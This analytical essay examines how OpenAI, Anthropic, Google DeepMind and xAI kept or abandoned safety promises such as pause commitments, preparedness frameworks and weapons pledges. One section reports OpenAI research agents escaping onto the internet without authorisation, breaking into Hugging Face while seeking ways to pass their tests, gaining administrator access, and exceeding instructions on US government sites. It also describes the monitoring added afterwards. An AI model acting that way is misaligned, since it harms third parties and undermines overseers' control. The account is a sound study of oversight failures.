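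It is disputed whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, made the team responsible for the technical work and for reporting regularly to the company's Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams, as part of a "streamlining process" before a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the original claim and reported that the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the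 team's head.

The *Report Card* nevertheless listed the team as dissolved in October. It also dated the dissolution to just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* dates it to days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. If CTech has the order right, the reorganisation cannot have caused the attack.

Even by OpenAI's account, the team has had little stability. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI reassigned him the next year. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025, which makes Scandinaro at least the third head to leave. The company's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026.

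Dissolving a team does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may have more influence than a separate group whose requests managers can refuse. To know whether OpenAI's effort shrank, we would need its safety headcount or share of compute before and after each change, but the public evidence is much cruder. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate suggesting that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but a single estimate cannot show a trend. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, when the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This was only one person's remark, but it is surprising because OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the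 subject in 2023.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI originally promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it replaced that rule on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the two rules may have much the same effect for many models.

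A new clause about competitors more clearly loosened OpenAI's commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

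In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI. The 2025 clause lets it lower its standards in response to a careless rival. The two rules are compatible because they cover different situations, but the second makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its least careful competitor. Anthropic had given itself a similar option six months earlier, although it had a different legal structure and a staff known for caution, so competition probably explains this change better than structure or culture.

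The most serious test of the framework so far came in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", the highest level in the framework, in Astra, an unreleased model it was evaluating. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A company that judges its own models has a strong reason to avoid such a finding, which brings expensive obligations. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI set out the safeguards that would govern how fast it proceeded. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

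This is good evidence that a commitment can hold when it is expensive, although OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that month, and announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as the model approached the top threshold. It may have been applying what it had learned, or it may have been loosening the rules so that it could release the model. OpenAI has since released Astra models to the public, and it would help to know whether they would have met the old requirements.

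### The mission without "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit used to describe its mission in tax filings as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate a financial return. According to the *Report Card*, it dropped the reference to safety as part of the 2025 restructuring. Its stated mission is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI had been using two descriptions of its mission and kept the one without "safely". Critics treat this as a broken promise, but that wording closely follows the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opened with it six months before the restructuring.

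The choice could still matter in a legal dispute. Under the agreement with California, the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and a mission that mentioned safety would have been easier to enforce against them. The phrase about financial return would also have been awkward for a company that had just removed the cap on its investors' profits. Of all the changes, this one is the hardest to reconcile with an explanation based on governance structure, because the mission was the central responsibility of the nonprofit's board, which had little to do with chip budgets.

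### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal system and then found a way onto the internet, both without OpenAI's authorisation. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 28 May, two days after the first unauthorised internet access, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices met the requirements of Californian and European law.

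OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the main source for what happened next. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. Security staff repaired it and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking abilities, but the leaders handling the crash did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. The agents soon got out again. While looking for ways to pass their tests, they broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

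Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security systems raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators connected the alarm to the attack the next day, and the company admitted its involvement on 21 July. That was quick, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. OpenAI had also run the tests without protections that it gives its customers. It later added some of these protections to the same tests and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more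 than a hundredfold.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. It is also writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The foundation's safety committee had the power to halt a release, but that was irrelevant here because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The committee could have required better safeguards for internal tests, but only if it knew the existing ones were inadequate. It failed at the first step in the earlier worked example, learning of the problem, and the information stopped several levels below any board.

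The failure to act on the warning fits the cultural account, since OpenAI had lost many of its safety specialists. However, OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with a conscientious team that reported what it saw through a procedure that didn't work. Knowing what the team did after it noticed the agents would help to distinguish poor culture from poor procedure, but the company has not said. California's attorney general is investigating, and in October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

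### Disclosures, pauses and a proposed limit

OpenAI became more open after the attack. In August it published a technical report alongside an independent investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. In September it disclosed several more incidents and set out a process for reporting future ones. On 25 September it said it was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

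*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of these cases. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In the other, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither case appears to have exposed private information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

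Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first pause, after the Hugging Face attack, had kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. No published rule forced OpenAI to stop for a fixed time, and Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses are stronger signs of commitment than any document, but both followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company, so we can't infer from them whether OpenAI would stop over a warning only its own staff had seen.

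After the attack, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor asking for stricter rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The *Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms are still voluntary. OpenAI may be willing to accept stricter rules if its competitors have to follow them too, which could explain why it asked for regulation while keeping its own reforms voluntary.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, includes the same condition. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up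 human control of the future. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The 2023 pledge at least contained a number, but it still proved too vague for the people relying on it.

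A promise can also lose its force without any change to its text. The New Yorker reports that while Dario Amodei was still at OpenAI, his top safety demand for a deal with Microsoft was that it preserve the Charter's promise to help a rival close to AGI. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed. The Charter's wording and the nonprofit's control did not change.

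### Which came first

| Event | Legal control | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment disbanded, May 2024 | Nonprofit, with most directors replaced | Sutskever and Leike had just left | Share sale at a value of about $86 billion |
| Framework loosened, April 2025 | Nonprofit, but OpenAI planned to end its control | Preparedness had lost its second head | OpenAI wanted to lift the cap on profits |
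| "Safely" dropped, 2025 restructuring | Nonprofit, through a new class of shares | Altman still in charge; many safety researchers gone | Cap on investors' profits removed |
| Preparedness reorganised, July 2026 | Nonprofit; two finance executives joined both boards that month | Heads of safety and ethics left that year | Preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Training paused, July and September 2026 | Nonprofit; Paul Christiano joined its board in September | Staff moved to security and safety work | Still preparing to sell shares |

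A charity had legal control of OpenAI on all of these dates, so legal control alone did not preserve the promises. But the governance structure also changed over this period. Of the six people on the board in mid-November 2023, only Altman and Adam D'Angelo were still on it when OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. The new directors had the same right to dismiss Altman, but the first two, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. All of the new directors had also seen that most of those who used that right lost their seats.

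Defenders of the structural explanation can fairly say that OpenAI tested a charity's control under a weakened board. If they also say that control works only when directors are determined to use it, they accept much of the safety culture explanation, because that determination depends on what the directors believe. A better defence is that the structure never covered most of these promises. Nobody outside management had a specific duty to check the chip budget or keep a team together. The foundation's safety committee does have specific power over releases, and it has requested two delays. Those delays are thin evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a structure protects only the decisions it specifically covers.

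It is just as hard to tell whether the departures were a cause or a result of the weakened promises. They look like a cause if the team lost its chips because Sutskever had lost his influence. But the shortage may have come first and prompted the departures, since Leike complained of struggling for compute in the months before he resigned. His own departure was probably both a result and a cause, since he left partly over a broken promise and OpenAI disbanded his team within days. Growing demand for chips to build and run commercial products could also have caused both the shortage and the departures, without either causing the other. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would show whether the team's share fell after November 2023 or was always tiny, but they are not public.

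Neither explanation fits the events of 2026 well. Many of the best-known safety researchers of 2023 had left, yet OpenAI twice stopped training, accepted expensive monitoring and described its own failures in detail. Its legal structure did not change between the warnings it missed in May and the pause in July, but in that time its agents attacked another company in public view. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and its leaders may sincerely have become more worried about safety, but fear of lawsuits, regulators and nervous investors would have led them to do much the same. These motives will be easier to tell apart if OpenAI sells its shares and public attention moves elsewhere, because the monitoring will still use chips that its product teams want.

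## What happened to Anthropic's promises under pressure

Anthropic's founders have run the company throughout, and its legal structure stayed largely in place from 2023 until the 2026 listing, so something else must explain why its promises changed over those years. The trust did slowly gain board seats, reaching a majority in April 2026. Anthropic's best-known promise weakened and then disappeared during this period, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger trust makes promises firmer. Defenders of the structure can reply that the promise disappeared two months before the trust got its majority.

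### How the promise to pause worked

The first RSP, which Anthropic wrote in September 2023, used a scale of AI Safety Levels modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. Claude 2, then the company's model, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Staff had to test for this each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold, and they designed the tests to trigger a warning slightly below the capabilities that worried them. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training.

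The policy largely ruled out the argument Anthropic later used to drop the promise. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk from its own models acceptable, since that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's 2023 response to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

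Anthropic could change any of these promises with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, and it did so several times. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models of the level below.

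Anthropic relaxed its level 3 security standard in May 2025, just as it had to meet it, though the old standard may have been badly chosen. That month it put its level 3 safeguards into effect for the first time. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) than from theft. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

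Karnofsky believes the policy also made Claude much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because everyone knew leadership had publicly set the goal. He thinks the policy worked mostly because missing the goal would have caused embarrassment and internal friction. This fits the cultural account of how promises work, although here the culture needed a written document to unite people behind the goal.

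### What the third version put in its place

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk low into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them on its own. It moved its own plans into a public roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments", and promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

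Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models and can all make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies in the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are at similar stages of development and some are careless.

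Both promises also depend on what counts as such a model, and Anthropic has revised the definition twice. The original definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. That change is defensible, because a constant pace is less alarming than an accelerating one, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

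The third version gave the trust a new power. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then inform the board and the trustees. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trustees could not veto the removal of the pause promise, but on paper they can now stop Anthropic from relying heavily on the argument that replaced it. However, managers first judge how heavily they are relying on that argument, and the board can amend the rule after consulting the trust.

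### The case for dropping the promise, and the objections

In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, says his main reason was that the old policy was badly designed, and that he had known for some time that regulation was unlikely.

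The old policy's higher levels would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by well-funded states. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky thinks it could not have put the protections in place in time without pausing, potentially for years. He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone, because the evidence about risk is unclear. When Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards, it could no longer show that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused alone under those conditions might seem to be raising a false alarm.

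Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with announcing the policy change before it was due to pause. Neither he nor Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". They object that Anthropic had benefited from people believing in the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that it was a binding commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now replies that he was describing what the conditions were, and that this was compatible with Anthropic later changing them.

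Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expressed surprise at how few critics could say who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of it. Another commenter raised his financial interest in the company. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its directors. But he made similar arguments before he joined the company, when he suggested that policies like the RSP include "escape clauses" in case a less careful developer was close to building more capable models.

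Mowshowitz also points out that the third version of the policy goes well beyond the previous version's escape clause, which applied only if a competitor was passing a danger threshold. The third version allows Anthropic to reach one first.

### Whether an amended promise has persisted

Anthropic did not break the promise, because it followed its own amendment procedure and had not declared that any model required a pause. But the promise no longer exists in substance. A company could follow its amendment procedure perfectly and end up with none of its original commitments.

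One defence is that the promise always included the right to amend it, so nobody was entitled to expect more. Habryka replies that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That is too strong, because Anthropic had to make its amendments public, and this one damaged its reputation among people whose good opinion it had sought. But the promise bound Anthropic only slightly more than its leaders' own belief that it was worth keeping, because the managers who would have had to carry out a pause were also the ones who proposed dropping it, and the board needed nobody else's consent.

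One test of how much an amendment matters is whether someone who relied on the old wording would have acted differently had they known the new one. Hardly anyone would have turned down a job at Anthropic because it tested its models every six months instead of every three, but someone who joined because the company had promised to stop might well have gone elsewhere.

### The assurance about the frontier

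Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had also promised not to push the frontier of AI capability. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him so in 2022 when justifying their decision to work there. Mowshowitz had the same impression and thinks the company must have known that many people did. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Dario Amodei had told early investors the same thing, but this claim is second-hand.

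Anthropic's written statements fell well short of a promise never to build the most capable model. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Habryka, who believes there was a promise, concedes that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous from outside. When he raised the matter with employees, many disputed that Anthropic had broken any such promise. Robert Long, another commentator, suggested the idea was not strictly part of the company's official position but was a strong impression that the company "gave off and benefited from".

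Some employees probably gave this assurance, but there is no good public evidence that the company authorised it. If it was a promise, it has lapsed, since by spring 2026 Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models clearly at the frontier. It had no written text, so nobody had to amend it. Bloom also complains that once the assurance had lapsed, people pointed to the RSP as the reason to trust Anthropic, and then the RSP's main promise was dropped too.

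In late 2025 Mikhail Samin used a number of such cases to argue that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He asked its staff to consider whether they should stop advancing AI capabilities or press for stronger governance. Some readers objected that he had not said what standard he was judging Anthropic by, such as other AI companies or companies in general. They also found it hard to separate what he knew from what he had inferred, and thought he had given too little weight to the possibility that the leaders had honestly changed their minds. Samin answered that a company can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. Another reader thought motives were irrelevant and only cared whether Anthropic would keep its commitments when it had an incentive to break them. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause promise three months later supports Samin on that narrower question. It is weaker evidence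 of dishonesty, because Anthropic announced the change openly and Karnofsky had long held the views behind it.

### Two restrictions that held

The same week the third version took effect, Anthropic refused to give up a different restriction. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using a supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

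Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause promise would also have justified giving in to the Pentagon. If a careful company refuses to supply the military, a less careful one may take its place, and a competitor did sign within hours. Anthropic refused anyway. Its leaders may have felt more strongly about surveillance and weapons than about a pause they had come to regard as pointless. The company may also have refused because it could afford to. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, which is small compared with the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. But the supply-chain designation threatened much more than the contract, and nobody could know in February how far the government would go.

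Amodei announced the refusal in his own name. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so better models could change his mind. Little is publicly known about what the directors or trustees did. The refusal therefore shows that the leadership would accept serious consequences, but not that anyone could have made it do so. Mowshowitz concludes from the contrast with the RSP that there is more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in its promise to take one later.

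Two months later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

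The restriction on general access to models of this class lasted about two months and ended when Anthropic had safeguards it considered adequate, much as the original RSP was meant to work. But the RSP did not require the restriction, because its danger thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic gave up some sales by waiting, but it also avoided blame for attacks using the model, and the restriction drew attention to how powerful the model was. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions covered by the policy, and the chief executive shares responsibility for approving risk reports. If Anthropic followed a similar process here, managers made the decision, but it is not publicly known whether the trustees or directors asked for the restriction.

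### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions about safety could reduce their returns. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that a delay surprised them, which gives managers some protection if they want to be cautious but does not oblige them to be. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that the prospectus presents harms from AI mainly as possible costs to the company. Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", which gives a listed company a new reason to say less about those dangers.

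Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The RSP treats the same capability as one of its most serious thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to be financially ready for a pause, but the governance commitments in the third version of the RSP omit that pledge. By October 2026 the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It need not pay all of that at once, and customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause. But those commitments assume rapid growth, which a long pause would put at risk.

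Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down fit this position. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and in his November essay on pacing he proposed legislation for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning Anthropic would use the rules to protect itself from competition.

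Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants most of the other measures to apply to the whole industry. The reasoning is the same as in the third RSP, except that a proposed law takes the place of the missing cooperation. The position is coherent, but it requires little of Anthropic until Congress acts. Still, the company went somewhat further than it said it must when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that November. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. It is debatable whether the delay meets those conditions, since six weeks may be too short and the company's shares rose on the news.

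### Belief, the trust, or something outsiders cannot see

| Decision | What happened | Main cost | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause promise, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped it | Trust among its supporters | Karnofsky led the rewrite; the policy required the board's approval after it consulted the trust |
| Limits on military use, February 2026 | Anthropic kept them | Federal business and a legal fight | Amodei announced it; the roles of the board and trust are unknown |
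| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic restricted it for about two months | Delayed sales | Unknown; managers normally approve releases |
| Next model's training, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks | Time lost to competitors | Amodei announced it; the roles of the board and trust are unknown |

The leaders' beliefs can explain all four decisions. They thought a lone pause would achieve nothing, and that surveillance, autonomous weapons and an unusually capable hacking model were worth a fight or a delay. The two February decisions are the best evidence for this, because the same people made opposite choices in the same week under the same structure. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders mostly infer the leaders' beliefs from their actions. Karnofsky is a partial exception, because anyone who had read his earlier writing on escape clauses could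 have predicted which way he would take the policy. He also says he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. If he published that document, people could check his beliefs against the company's later conduct.

The same evidence may count against the part of the cultural account that relies on staff. Employees had repeatedly told Habryka that the RSP was binding, and the company dropped its central promise anyway. It is less clear what they privately expected. Habryka doubts that anyone had deceived them, since he says they drafted the policy themselves. Karnofsky reports a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the new roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. Employees may have been persuaded, or they may have had no means of stopping the change. If they did share a norm in favour of pausing, that norm did not preserve the promise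 once leaders had turned against the promise.

There is no public sign that the trust forced Anthropic to keep a promise or stopped it from abandoning one, as critics who call it powerless would expect. But the trustees work in private, and *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an account in the Swiss magazine Bilanz of who controls the company, describes the trust as both opaque and able to stop company decisions. Managers may have restricted Mythos Preview because they expected the trustees to object, but they might equally have done so without the trust.

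The clearest sign of the trust's influence may be a change in its own powers. About two weeks after the trust gained its board majority, Anthropic amended the RSP to let the trust demand outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The amendment also guaranteed the trust regular briefings. Trustees who wanted real authority would ask for these changes, which address the shortage of independent information that weakened OpenAI's board in 2023. But the timing could be a coincidence, because the third version of the RSP was new and Anthropic was revising it often.

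Outsiders will learn more if Anthropic publishes a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the same risks. The current policy requires the trustees to approve such a report, so for the first time they would share public responsibility for a decision to go ahead. They could explain themselves in the closing commentary that Anthropic (2026) gives the trust in the company's yearly report on how it is serving the public.

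## Comparing companies with different structures

If legal structures make AI companies keep their promises, companies without such structures should drop more of their promises. A charity oversees OpenAI and Anthropic has a trust, so the comparison also needs companies with neither, such as Google, which is an ordinary corporation, and xAI, which gave up a special legal status after about a year.

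### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google's best-known AI promise came out of a staff protest. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When word of the contract spread, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to pull out and to promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training.

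No trustee, charity or regulator could enforce the principles, and Google's management could rewrite them at any time. The pledge depended entirely on the staff who had demanded it and the leaders who had agreed to it. The pledge still seems to have affected at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some government certifications it needed, so it might have lost anyway.

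Google withdrew the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not list things it will not build.

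Google's pledge lasted more than twice as long as Anthropic's promise to pause, although Anthropic had a trust and Google had nothing similar. That counts against the simplest structural explanation. But Google earns most of its money from advertising and could turn down weapons work without much harm to its business, whereas Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for long. We therefore can't infer much from how long a promise lasted without also knowing how hard it was to keep.

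Google's staff had less influence by the time the pledge ended. The company laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the next month nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still cited "retaliation complaints and employee dissent over military contracts" at DeepMind. Many of Google's employees therefore still held the norm behind the pledge when management dropped it. The cultural account needs to allow that staff norms may protect a promise only while leaders share them or fear losing the people who do.

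Companies with unusual structures also became more willing to work with armed forces. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI, and all four reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of these four, only Anthropic and OpenAI had unusual structures at the time.

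### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. As part of the sale, DeepMind's founders, including Hassabis, secured promises that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and would not put DeepMind's work to military use. Google never published the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever restrained anyone.

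The founders then spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure, possibly like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

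Google could refuse because it already owned DeepMind. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have turned down the deal, and they used it to get promises rather than shares or board seats that would let somebody enforce those promises. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their governance structures before their largest investors arrived.

DeepMind is a useful comparison because its founders also worried about powerful AI and wanted legal protection against commercial control, but didn't get it. An independent DeepMind might have kept its ban on military work, but Hassabis, who helped obtain that ban in 2014, signed the 2025 post that defended dropping Google's pledge. If he had sincerely changed his mind, an independent board would have had to overrule its chief executive to keep the promise, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023.

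### xAI gives up its legal status

Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company. The next month it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still described itself in court as a "Nevada benefit corporation" in November 2024, in a suit against OpenAI, and as late as May 2025. The change became public in August 2025, when CNBC and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote about it.

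*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a specialist comparison of the legal arrangements of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, still called xAI a benefit corporation about a year after it had stopped being one. OpenAI could not make a comparable change so quietly, because its agreement with California requires it to notify the attorney general.

The status probably did little to restrain xAI. It required directors to consider how their decisions affected society, but Fan and Nguyen report that Musk was the only director, so he would have had to restrain himself. xAI's decision to give up the status therefore does not show what would happen if a company removed a strong governance structure.

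xAI's conduct before and after the change is also hard to compare, because the company was only 14 months old in May 2024 and had no published safety policy. That month, at a summit in Seoul, it and other companies promised to publish one. Its draft, released in February 2025, set specific capability thresholds and committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. It released the model without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. The final policy came out in August without those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents that it also lacked the commitment to outside testing of safeguards, and said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement of certain threats, where the draft had promised to do so immediately.

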